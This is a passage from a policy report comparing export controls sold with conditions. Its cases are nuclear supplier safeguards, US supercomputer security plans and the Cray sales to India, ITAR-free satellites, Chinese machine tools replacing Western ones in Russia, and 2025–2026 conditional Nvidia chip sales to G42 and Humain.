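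The guidelines came with a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment that members would export only under safeguards. Buyers had to promise not to use these items for explosives and to protect them physically. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They did not agree on full-scope safeguards, which France and West Germany opposed. The German reactor for Argentina and the French fuel for Tarapur complied with the guidelines because inspectors had access to what the seller supplied.

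France was the hardest seller to bring in. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it wanted the talks kept confidential. India's nuclear test and American pressure helped persuade it, as did terms modest enough to let France and West Germany keep most of their business. The two competitors also gave up the most dangerous sales within months of each other, so neither could take the other's orders for long. France announced in December 1976 that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany made a similar announcement in June 1977. In 1978 France also backed out of a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan.

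The group did not hold another general meeting until 1991. By then, Germany and France had decided to require full-scope safeguards for new contracts, which removed the main obstacle to a shared policy. In 1992 the members made these safeguards a common condition of supply, though contracts signed earlier could go ahead.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War gave the suppliers a new reason to cooperate. The full-scope condition would not have stopped the programme, because Iraq had already accepted safeguards on all its declared activities. The group's new controls on dual-use equipment, also agreed in 1992, were a more direct response to Iraq. So was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets IAEA inspectors visit more places and look for activities a country has not declared.

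By the 1990s, sellers also lost fewer orders by requiring full-scope safeguards than they would have in 1978, because Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had stopped resisting them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, by 2014 only India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, so sellers could require full-scope safeguards from nearly every possible customer without losing the sale.

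Common terms did not block every route to enrichment or reprocessing technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan acquired such technology either secretly or before the suppliers' group existed. Pakistan, for example, obtained enrichment technology through a smuggling network.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is voluntary and its guidelines are not binding, so a large member can depart from them with little penalty. In 2001, Russia sold fuel for India's Tarapur reactors under an exception meant for safety emergencies, although most other members objected.

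The United States wanted a broader exception. It had negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, but the full-scope condition barred the other members, and in principle American companies, from selling reactors there. In September 2008 the group exempted India from the condition. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted before consenting.

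India thus gained access to foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and its unsafeguarded military plants. In Choi's view, India's importance as a market and strategic partner prevailed over the non-proliferation rules. But American reactor makers gained little from the exemption. By 2025 no American company had started a reactor in India, partly because an Indian law could make equipment suppliers pay for an accident. Russia, meanwhile, kept building at Kudankulam under a 1988 agreement.

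China joined the group in 2004, when it had already built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build another. It later supplied two more there and said its earlier agreements covered them. The United States and other members disputed this. China then built two much larger reactors near Karachi and started a fifth unit at Chashma in 2024. The group had not given Pakistan an exemption like India's.

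Pakistan could not have bought these reactors from any supplier but China, so one supplier with the capacity to build them was enough to defeat the condition. The effect on weapons is limited, because the Chinese reactors are under IAEA inspection and Pakistan makes its bomb material in other plants. But the other suppliers could no longer make Pakistan choose between buying foreign reactors and keeping its unsafeguarded plants, and after 2008 they could also no longer argue that every buyer faced the same rule.

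### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

American law requires a country to sign a cooperation agreement before it can receive US nuclear material or reactors. These are called 123 agreements, after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States has used them to ask for more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, and two neighbouring countries responded very differently.

| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
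|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Permanently renounced | Possible after a two-year joint study |
| Reprocessing | Permanently renounced | No comparable ban |
| Additional Protocol | Accepted | Not required |
| First large reactors | Bought from South Korea | Not yet built; agreement favours US companies |

The UAE accepted the strictest American terms and then bought its reactors from South Korea, which beat bids from the United States and France. The Breakthrough Institute's *Saudi Arabia May Not Buy What White House is Selling* attributes South Korea's success to generous financing, risk-sharing and a record of finishing large nuclear projects on time and on budget. The UAE did not choose South Korea to avoid American conditions. It had already agreed to them, and the sale needed US permission because South Korea's reactor descended from an American design.

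The United States demanded that Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment, and Saudi Arabia refused both. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) dates the talks to 2008, and analysts at the Arms Control Association (2026) say the two demands repeatedly stalled them. Saudi Arabia also invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for two reactors. Although it had these other sellers to choose from, it went almost two decades without either accepting the American terms or buying reactors elsewhere.

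The US government gave way. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia declared that American companies would be the kingdom's "civil nuclear cooperation partners of choice", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The two governments signed the 123 agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. The agreement provides for a list of qualified suppliers, which the Arms Control Association sees as a way to favour US companies. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, says the plan is to build AP1000 reactors, which Westinghouse designs.

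In place of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted a special safeguards agreement for sites where it cooperates with the United States. IAEA inspectors can enter these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. The agreement does not give them similar access to other Saudi sites, where anyone hiding an enrichment plant would put it. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has nevertheless called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

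If the joint study finds enrichment worthwhile, US companies and their foreign suppliers would build the plant. Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the plant would at first enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and that a later study would consider going to 20 per cent. US companies would control the plant and would not share the technology. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent enriched, but reaching 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to get there.

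These terms also differ from the guidelines the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 2011, which the United States had pushed for. Under those guidelines, members should sell enrichment technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, suitable arrangements with the IAEA. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's published proliferation assessment does not discuss how the deal's departure from the guidelines might affect them.

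Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the agreement as a way to keep Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China or Russia. As a senator, he had co-written a bill to require the terms the agreement leaves out. His argument is plausible for reactors, since companies from both countries had been invited to bid, but weaker for enrichment. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service found no supplier that planned to transfer enrichment technology, and Russia's own multinational enrichment centre keeps the technology from its foreign partners, who pledge not to enrich at home. Rivals may have loosened their terms since then, but the United States may have relaxed its own more than it had to.

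By 3 December 2026 the Senate had not voted on a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) gives 13 December as the end of the review period, while the Associated Press reports that the deal would take effect after 14 December. To block the deal, both chambers would have to vote against it. Senator Jeff Merkley, who leads the opposition, says the House cannot vote in time, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

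After the review ends, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters before cooperation can start. Trump has said he will not complete the deal unless Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force in December but warns that the Democratic majorities arriving in January could make it hard to carry out.

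Other buyers may ask for the same concession. Senator Ed Markey predicts that the UAE, Egypt and Turkey will accept nothing less than Saudi Arabia's terms. Markey is campaigning against the Saudi deal, but the UAE's 2009 agreement does allow it to ask for renegotiation if the United States gives another country in the region better terms.

### Why Russia sells so many reactors

Critics of strict conditions often point to Russia's success. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* counts 33 foreign-supplied power reactors on which construction has started since 2000. Russia and China supplied 19 of them, and the United States supplied four. In 2018, Russia's state company Rosatom had contracts for 22 reactors in nine countries, while Westinghouse had none.

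The best evidence that American rules are to blame is Glasgow and colleagues' comparison of US export controls with those of Russia, Japan, South Korea and France as of mid-2011. Most of the other countries had a single licensing agency, while the United States divided the work among four. The Department of Energy took from six months to well over a year to authorise exports of technology and assistance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually needed a year or more for a first export of a reactor or its fuel. The other governments had shorter deadlines or faster procedures.

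The American nuclear industry's trade association commissioned this comparison of rules. It shows that buying from an American company meant more delay and paperwork, but it doesn't measure how many buyers left as a result.

Its findings on safeguards terms fit the critics' claim less well. The American consent rule for used fuel worries buyers who have nowhere to store the fuel. But Japan, South Korea and France ask for many of the same rights, and of the five countries only Russia asks for no more than the group's weaker common requirement. If such terms decided orders, South Korea should also have had trouble winning orders in the UAE.

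Russia's finance and state backing are easier to link to particular sales. Russia lent Belarus $10 billion for the country's first nuclear power station. Brennan (2025), *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, names state-backed finance, simpler decision-making and Russia's willingness to take back used fuel as the main attractions. State support also lets a vendor keep its suppliers and workforce through years without orders. American companies mostly could not do this, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

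Safeguards terms are hard to separate from the commercial offer when it comes to used fuel. A buyer that can return its used fuel to Russia avoids paying to store it and does not need American permission to send it abroad. Looser terms may therefore account for some of Russia's appeal, but a rival supplier that relaxed its consent rules without taking the fuel back would match only part of the offer.

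For most orders, a supplier's finance, state backing and construction record probably matter more than its safeguards terms. Before the 2026 agreement, the Breakthrough Institute made this point about Saudi Arabia, arguing that the United States could give up its enrichment ban and still lose the reactor order. The clause favouring American companies is meant to prevent that, but it doesn't make their reactors cheaper or quicker to build.

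## Supercomputers, satellites and machine tools sold with conditions

Supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, were the first compute that companies sold under end-use checks, which makes them the closest precedent for AI chips. A supercomputer that could forecast monsoons could also help design a nuclear weapon, so the US government allowed sales to many countries only under strict terms. In 1987 India accepted close American supervision of a supercomputer, although it had refused full-scope safeguards on its nuclear plants.

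### What the buyer of a supercomputer promised

The buyer signed a security safeguard plan, a set of promises about who would use the machine and for what. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives a standard version from after 2006. The buyer could run only work that BIS had approved, and none on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The buyer also needed permission to resell the computer, pass it to anyone else in the country or make it faster.

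The buyer also had to keep the computer in a secure building and use software that gave access only to authorised people and recorded what they did. Its security staff had to inspect programs where necessary, remove any that broke the terms, and keep usage records for at least two years. American officials could visit at short notice, read the records and analyse the programs themselves.

Remote use needed separate permission from BIS if the person could create, load or run a program. This covered an engineer in another city who ran a simulation, but not a bank clerk who typed transactions into an approved program. BIS therefore had a working rule on remote access to exported computers long before November 2026, although it covered only machines whose owners had signed such a plan.

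These terms are more intrusive than any of the checks Avellar and Grunewald propose for AI chips, none of which involves officials reading a customer's programs. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate, so the full terms applied mainly to government bodies and research institutes. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports, still required safeguard plans for high-performance computers.

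Officials found it easier to check where a computer was than how it was used. US law required them to visit every high-performance computer exported after 18 November 1997 to countries that raised security concerns. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that they had completed checks on 104 of the 390 exported in the 1998 fiscal year. All 104 results were favourable, but an unfinished check had detected the possible diversion of two computers to a military user. GAO explained that almost two-thirds of the 286 unchecked exports had gone to China, which did not allow such visits before June 1998.

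Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO in the Senate, added that the visits did not verify end use. A favourable result meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence. To learn more, the official would have had to review the usage records.

### Common terms with Japan

A buyer who found these conditions too intrusive had few other suppliers to choose from. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, describes Japan as the only other serious producer of supercomputers and its controls as equally strict.

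The two governments had followed similar procedures for some years and concluded an understanding on them on 6 June 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) set out the terms, which covered any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second. An H100 performs about ten million times as many, though at much lower precision. For sales to countries of concern, such as those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both governments would require strict safeguards and consult each other before each export. They also hoped to bring in several European countries where new suppliers were emerging.

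Nuclear suppliers took from 1975 to 1992 to agree on full-scope safeguards. For supercomputers, only two governments had to agree, and their agreement prevented most of the switching between suppliers that a strict American rule would otherwise have caused. But it covered only finished machines above a certain speed, so a country could still buy many small processors and connect them.

### India's Cray and India's own machine

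India wanted a supercomputer from Cray Research, the leading American maker, to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor reported that negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock.

India and Washington still disagreed about the model, because India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24 and Washington considered it too advanced. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India settled in October 1987 for the single-processor XMP-14, at $20 million. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller machine met the country's needs and used the same processors as the larger one.

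The computer went to a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi, where, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, it stayed under direct US security until 1994. The conditions had some effect. Auerbach's 1993 Washington Post report, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites Indian newspaper accounts that the centre turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the computer for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

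A second sale failed after the US government spent two years arguing over how to prevent the computer from being diverted to weapons work. Cray had built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India withdrew in December 1992. By then the computer's technology was 11 years old and nobody else wanted it, so Cray used it to test spare parts. Business Standard instead reports that a US limit on computer speed forced Cray to abandon the sale in 1991. The first account, by Auerbach, is probably more accurate because he wrote it only three months after the sale collapsed and quoted Cray's staff, though a speed limit could have been part of the dispute.

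Meanwhile, the Indian government had given its own engineers about $10 million to build a supercomputer. Within three years they had the PARAM, which divided its work among as many as 256 small, readily available computers.

Auerbach attributes the programme to India's weariness with licensing battles. The refusal of the XMP-24 and the conditions on the XMP-14 came early enough to have prompted it, but the failure of the second sale came too late, because India was already selling PARAMs in 1991. India might well have developed something like the PARAM without a dispute, since a laboratory in Bangalore had shown in 1986 that it could build a parallel computer.

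The conditions seem to explain better than the refusal and the delays why India's defence and nuclear bodies built their own machines. A larger Cray would not have helped their scientists, since the US would have barred their work from that one too. Martin and Raghuram also connect the barred uses with the decision to build. A university or weather office had no barred work, so it had more reason to mind the refusal and the delays.

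Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, blamed the conditions. She said that Cray's product was superior, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at having to give up control over its use. Cray wanted lighter rules, which is a reason to treat her account with caution. But it still carries some weight, because sellers rarely admit that their product's lead has become too small to win over a buyer.

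By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. Such comparisons tend to overstate the speed of machines with many processors, which reach full speed only on work that divides neatly among them. Auerbach gives the PARAM's price as $350,000, against $10 million for a basic Cray, but the PARAM sold at that price may not have been the fast model. When India announced a new PARAM some years later, India Environment Portal's *Giga hit or mega flop?* estimated that American computers could still run ten times as fast.

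PARAM was only a minor rival abroad. Auerbach lists 14 buyers, at least five of them foreign: universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and two Russian research institutes. Martin and Raghuram later counted 30 machines sold, only four of them abroad.

India also kept buying American technology. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* describes later PARAMs that ran on processors from Sun Microsystems and then IBM. US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) said that Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer in 1996 to the same Bangalore institute that had given up on its Cray.

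Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, thought India's need to build its own computer vindicated US policy. He was partly right, since India had to wait and got a machine well below Cray's best. But India could use the PARAM in its nuclear programme without restrictions, whereas the guards at the weather centre had kept missile engineers off the Cray.

### Satellites without American parts

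In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts from dual-use licensing to the stricter licensing used for weapons. According to Connectivity Business' *US government report recommends satellite export changes*, it acted after revelations that American companies had given unauthorised technical help to China's rocket programme. The U.S. Departments of Defense and State (2012) noted that satellites and related items were the only dual-use goods the law required officials to treat as weapons, while the president could decide how to treat all others.

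The change took effect in 1999 and brought satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on weapons exports. Milbank's *ITAR Reform*, a law firm's summary, explains that a single ITAR part makes an entire foreign product subject to ITAR. Every foreign commercial satellite had American parts at the time, so the US government could prevent almost any satellite from flying on a Chinese rocket, whoever built or owned it.

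The French company Alcatel responded in the early 2000s by planning an "ITAR-free" satellite with no American parts. Its satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space. Operators who bought one of these satellites needed no American permission and could launch it on Chinese rockets, which were sometimes cheaper. By 2012 several foreign makers were advertising ITAR-free models, according to FlightGlobal.

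American companies that made satellite parts therefore lost business, as did those that made whole satellites. Even if a satellite operator in Asia never considered an American satellite, the rule gave it a reason to prefer a European one without American components.

Most accounts agree that the US share of the market fell. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* says the law limited American manufacturers' foreign sales and encouraged rivals to expand. The size of the fall is less certain, partly because a manufacturer's share of revenue can be much different from its share of satellites sold. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*, a secondary source, puts the US share at 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent after it, figures best treated as rough. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to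 over 20 per cent in 2004, and estimates that US manufacturers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion after 1999, mainly because of ITAR.

If these shares are comparable, Alcatel's gain of about ten percentage points accounts for less than a third of the 33-point American loss. Some of that gain may have had little to do with ITAR-free satellites, since Alcatel only announced its plan in the early 2000s and a new design takes years to reach customers. European makers may have improved, as they had with reactors.

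The Space Review also mentions a major downturn in the same years. As with reactors, the downturn could explain some of the lost sales, but it would lower the American share only if it hit American companies' customers harder than other companies' customers. The estimate of billions in losses includes sales to China, some of which Congress presumably meant to stop. Satellite executives put the number of contracts lost outside China at only three to six.

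CSIS has argued that people often overstate the impact of ITAR-free satellites, and that there are other explanations for why the US loosened the rules in 2014. The evidence supports some scepticism about the size of the effect. But there probably was one, because a manufacturer is unlikely to remove every American part from a satellite and advertise the fact unless some customers care.

Congress restored the president's discretion in a law that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce. Officials then moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, had said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost market share would never return. Alcatel's successor had already paid for its new designs, so the looser American rules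 gave it no reason to drop them.

### Machine tools for Russia

Machine tools cut and shape metal parts, and arms factories need precise ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments largely banned their sale to Russia, and Russian buyers could not avoid the ban by making promises. Buyers in other countries could still get the machines on condition that they promised not to send them on.

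The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Machine Tools Serve as Russia's Safety Net* adds up Russia's imports in four categories, including computer-controlled lathes and machining centres. The figures in the last two rows below are its totals multiplied by its estimates of China's share.

| | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | January–November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total imports, $ million | 548 | 588 | 613 | 878 |
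| China's share | 13% | 28% | Nearly 60% | About 90% |
| From China, $ million | 71 | 165 | 368 | 790 |
| From elsewhere, $ million | 477 | 423 | 245 | 88 |

Between 2021 and 2023, Russia's imports from other countries fell by about $335 million and its imports from China rose by about $625 million. That is a displacement rate of 187 per cent by value, even without counting December 2023. Replacement cannot explain all of the increase from China. Russia was expanding its arms production and would have wanted more machines anyway, and Chinese sellers could charge more once their competitors had left.

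Other counts are lower. *Russian Machine Tool Industry*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, puts China's share at 20 per cent before the invasion, 62 per cent at the end of 2022 and 71 per cent in 2024. *Third Best Option*, a Ukrainian study from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives 80 to 90 per cent for 2023 and 2024. The sources may define machine tools differently, or only some may count a German machine shipped from China as Chinese. All of them show China taking most of the market within about a year.

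Russian buyers probably gave up some precision, but import values don't measure how much. They can rise because of higher prices or more machines, and they don't reveal how precisely a lathe cuts. Russian factories' continued purchases are better evidence. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research group, found that Russia was still importing computer-controlled machine tools from countries that publicly supported Ukraine. Buyers would hardly have gone to that trouble if Chinese machines had suited every job.

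Many of the Chinese machines also have German or Japanese control systems, made by Siemens, Heidenhain or Fanuc. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases imports of machine tools* (2025), which relays Ukrainian military intelligence, attributes this mainly to habit, since Russian workers know these systems and factories have written most of their part designs for them. A Russian factory could therefore change lathe makers fairly easily, but retraining its staff and rewriting its programs for a new control system would have cost far more.

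UNITED24 Media's *Russia Talks Self-Reliance* reports that 98 per cent of the machine tools Russia bought in 2024 were foreign, and that Russian manufacturers could not match Chinese brands on price or quality.

Article 12g of the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia is meant to stop resale through other countries. Since March 2024, it has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers outside the EU. The contracts must include adequate remedies for a breach, and exporters must report any breach they learn of to the authorities. Sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

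An honest distributor in Kazakhstan loses very little by signing the clause, but a dishonest one can sign and resell anyway, and the exporter must then discover the resale and sue in a distant court. The clause also doesn't apply to lathes that a Chinese company makes and sells itself.

South Korea's experience suggests that closer attention from the authorities can have some effect on resale. S&P Global found that South Korean machine-tool exports to Kazakhstan averaged $3 million a month from June 2023 to April 2024, then fell in May, after a South Korean agency published detailed guidance on exporters' duties. One month of data is weak evidence, and the route was small. Even if every machine had gone on to Russia, they would have made up less than 4 per cent of Russia's monthly machine-tool imports in 2023.

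### How fast buyers switched, and what they gave up

| Product | Where buyers turned | Time taken | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | India built its own | About three years | Top speed |
| Satellites | European makers | Several years | American parts, with no clear loss of quality |
| Machine tools | China | One to two years | Probably precision in the most demanding work |

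Russian buyers switched fastest because China already supplied more than a quarter of their imported machine tools in 2021 and only had to sell them more. European companies knew how to build satellites but had to find or design replacements for the American parts. India started without an alternative supplier or a supercomputer of its own.

How quickly a buyer switches to an alternative does not seem to depend on how much it resented the terms. India had argued over Cray's safeguards since the mid-1980s, but it still bought one machine under them and ordered another because it had nothing comparable until the PARAM was ready.

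In two of the three cases, the buyer's replacement still relied on a key Western component. The later PARAMs used an American processor, and the Chinese lathes used a German or Japanese controller. Sales figures for finished machines would make both look like complete switches. Satellites are the exception because the rule on parts was stricter. A single American part would have brought the whole satellite back under ITAR, which gave manufacturers a reason to remove every American part.

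### What exporters reported in 1986 and 2026

Well-known cases are a biased sample, because people remember the Cray that nobody bought better than the thousands of ordinary sales that went through. In 1986, consultants to a National Academies panel asked American exporters about their sales over the previous 12 months. The panel published the results in 1987 in *Balancing the National Interest*. Its chapter "An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls" reports the answers of 170 companies, which together made about 28 per cent of US high-technology sales abroad.

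- 52 per cent had lost sales primarily because of export controls.
- 38 per cent had existing customers who said they would prefer non-US suppliers, to avoid entanglement in the controls.
- 26 per cent had customers outside the communist bloc turn down deals because of the controls, in more than 212 cases altogether.

These percentages are shares of companies, not of customers or sales, so a company with a thousand customers counts towards the 38 per cent even if only one of them complained. The 26 per cent is about 44 companies, which lost an average of roughly five deals each. Customers who said they would prefer another supplier may not have switched.

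The answers may also overstate the effect because of who gave them. Merrill, in *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes*, says that the respondents do not represent American exporters as a whole. The consultants sent the questionnaire through trade associations, and companies hurt by the controls had more reason to reply and an interest in lighter rules. Hardly any foreign buyers took part, so the answers rest on what American companies believed about their customers' motives. The panel noted that customers rarely explain their choice of supplier and that companies keep no statistics on lost sales.

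The survey is also somewhat biased toward understating the effect of export controls. Almost all respondents held export licences, so the survey missed companies that the rules had deterred from exporting altogether. A company may also hesitate to admit that it lost a sale because of controls, since other customers might then doubt its reliability.

Merrill also reports two estimates that depend less on opinion. In 1984 the Commerce Department lifted controls on about half the categories of analytic instruments, such as laboratory measuring devices, then reimposed most of them eight months later. After allowing for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the consultants estimated that exports rose by about 7 per cent when the department lifted the controls and fell to 12 per cent below their expected level when it reimposed them. The analysis used only 30 quarters of data, and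 the evidence for the rise is weaker than that for the fall.

The other estimate concerns requirements much closer to an end-use condition. Some American exporters held distribution licences, which let them ship repeatedly to approved foreign firms without seeking permission each time. From May 1985, those firms had to screen their own customers, keep records and accept audits by the exporter and the US government. Nvidia's neocloud customers faced fairly similar demands in November 2026.

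Within a year, 1,175 of the 3,686 approved firms in Merrill's sample had lost their approval or given it up. About half of the explanations were unrelated to the burden of the new rules (a firm had stopped ordering, for example), while 40 per cent cited the expense of complying or a refusal to comply. Business with the departing firms usually continued under another kind of licence.

Exporters linked an immediate loss of business to only 164 of the firms, about 4 per cent of the original total. They expected to lose $78.6 million over three years. Exporters in the survey shipped nearly $3.7 billion a year under such licences, so the expected loss was about 0.7 per cent of those shipments. The loss could have grown, because some of the remaining firms had cut their orders and others were looking for new suppliers.

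The loss from an audit requirement was therefore much smaller than the share of companies reporting lost sales suggests. Delay may do more damage than the terms themselves. While one American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 laboratory instrument to a medical institute in Eastern Europe, a German competitor sold several similar ones in the region.

*Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) concluded that most of the cost of US controls came from sales lost in countries the controls did not target. Importers there worried about terms that only the United States imposed. Unless American companies had a near-monopoly, the targeted countries could mostly get the goods anyway.

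Exporters made similar complaints in 2026. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 73 per cent of companies reported losing sales to Chinese competitors because of licence delays, and 36 per cent reported losing at least tens of millions of dollars. For 82 per cent, most pending applications covered products with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. The companies judged comparability themselves, and exporters waiting for licences have an incentive to overstate how good the alternatives are. The council also represents companies that trade with China and wants faster licensing.

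## AI chip buyers in the Gulf and in China

In late 2025, the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's AI chips to buyers in the Gulf and China, with conditions. One company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Saudi Arabia could buy Blackwell chips, and approved Chinese companies could buy the H200, from the older Hopper generation. The first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s intended for China were still in Hong Kong.

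Companies in both the Gulf and China wanted the chips. The Emirati government spent years bargaining for them, while China's government kept most of them out, so the difference between the two cases only partly reflects how buyers respond to verification conditions.

### What G42 gave up

G42 is the UAE's main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan controls it, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. He is the country's national-security adviser and the president's brother.

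G42's dealings with China worried Washington. While preparing a deal with Microsoft, G42 reportedly agreed with the US government to end those dealings completely in exchange for advanced AI technology and chips. *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, presents this as something people believe, not as established fact. A complete break would have covered Chinese equipment as well as Chinese partners.

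In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, Varma reports in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that the Biden administration supported the partnership while it tightened chip controls elsewhere. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit Core42, says the UAE also signed an "intergovernmental assurance agreement". He says in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that the agreement led G42 to design a controlled setting for American chips, with advice from the US government and Microsoft.

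G42 weakened its position in later negotiations by giving up other suppliers, which an end-use condition does not normally require. A buyer that has removed one supplier's equipment has to pay to bring it back, so the remaining supplier can ask for more before the buyer leaves.

The chips were slow to arrive. According to ServerNews, American worries about China lasted so long that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, tried to sell its own chips to the UAE. Because of the same worries, Cerebras, an American chip company with close financial ties to G42, had to satisfy US regulators and postpone its stock-market listing.

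### Who checks the chips in the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. National Law Review's estimate for the closely related B300 implies about 54,000 TPP per chip. If a GB300 counts the same, each approval covers roughly 1.9 billion TPP, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. Renting less than 1 per cent of that to Chinese companies would cross the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

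Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was discussing these with the companies and would monitor compliance. The statement did not specify the requirements, so other buyers in the region could hardly estimate what compliance would cost them. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publicising the requirements.

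AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, says the chips will run in what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment. This combines physical security, login restrictions, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logs, and measures to keep the regulated chips separate. Al Kaissi describes the physical security as protection against diversion and the other measures as protection against unauthorised access.

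In February 2026 G42 announced a further Assurance Compute Framework. It has two main parts:

- a "common operating picture", meaning a continuous record of where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised
- cryptographic tracking of how much computing the chips do, down to the tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

The announcement mostly describes what G42 intended to build. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress the framework was a pilot for a possible voluntary model. *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that, after a meeting with Emirati officials in March, the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational"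 but said G42 and its partners were still exploring the common operating picture. By spring 2026, then, G42 had controls on access to its chips but was still planning continuous tracking of their use.

If G42 completes the framework, the US government will get far more information than it would from the checks on use that Avellar and Grunewald rate as low or medium. But G42 will produce the records itself, so their value will depend on whether an outsider can verify them against the machines.

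BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, the Commerce Department approved a private consultancy, Alvarez & Marsal, as the outside security consultant for part of the Shaheen III supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes how the university met the terms of its export licence. KAUST had a committee that evaluated research projects, and it extended the committee's work to cover AI model controls, end-use screening and data rules. The new part of the machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026.

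Alvarez & Marsal sell this kind of oversight and want it to become standard in chip exports. They disclose that some of their team helped design G42's controlled environment while working for another firm. Their evidence of success is mostly that the machines perform well and that KAUST finished on schedule. This supports the claim that a buyer can operate under strict terms, but it doesn't show that nobody broke them.

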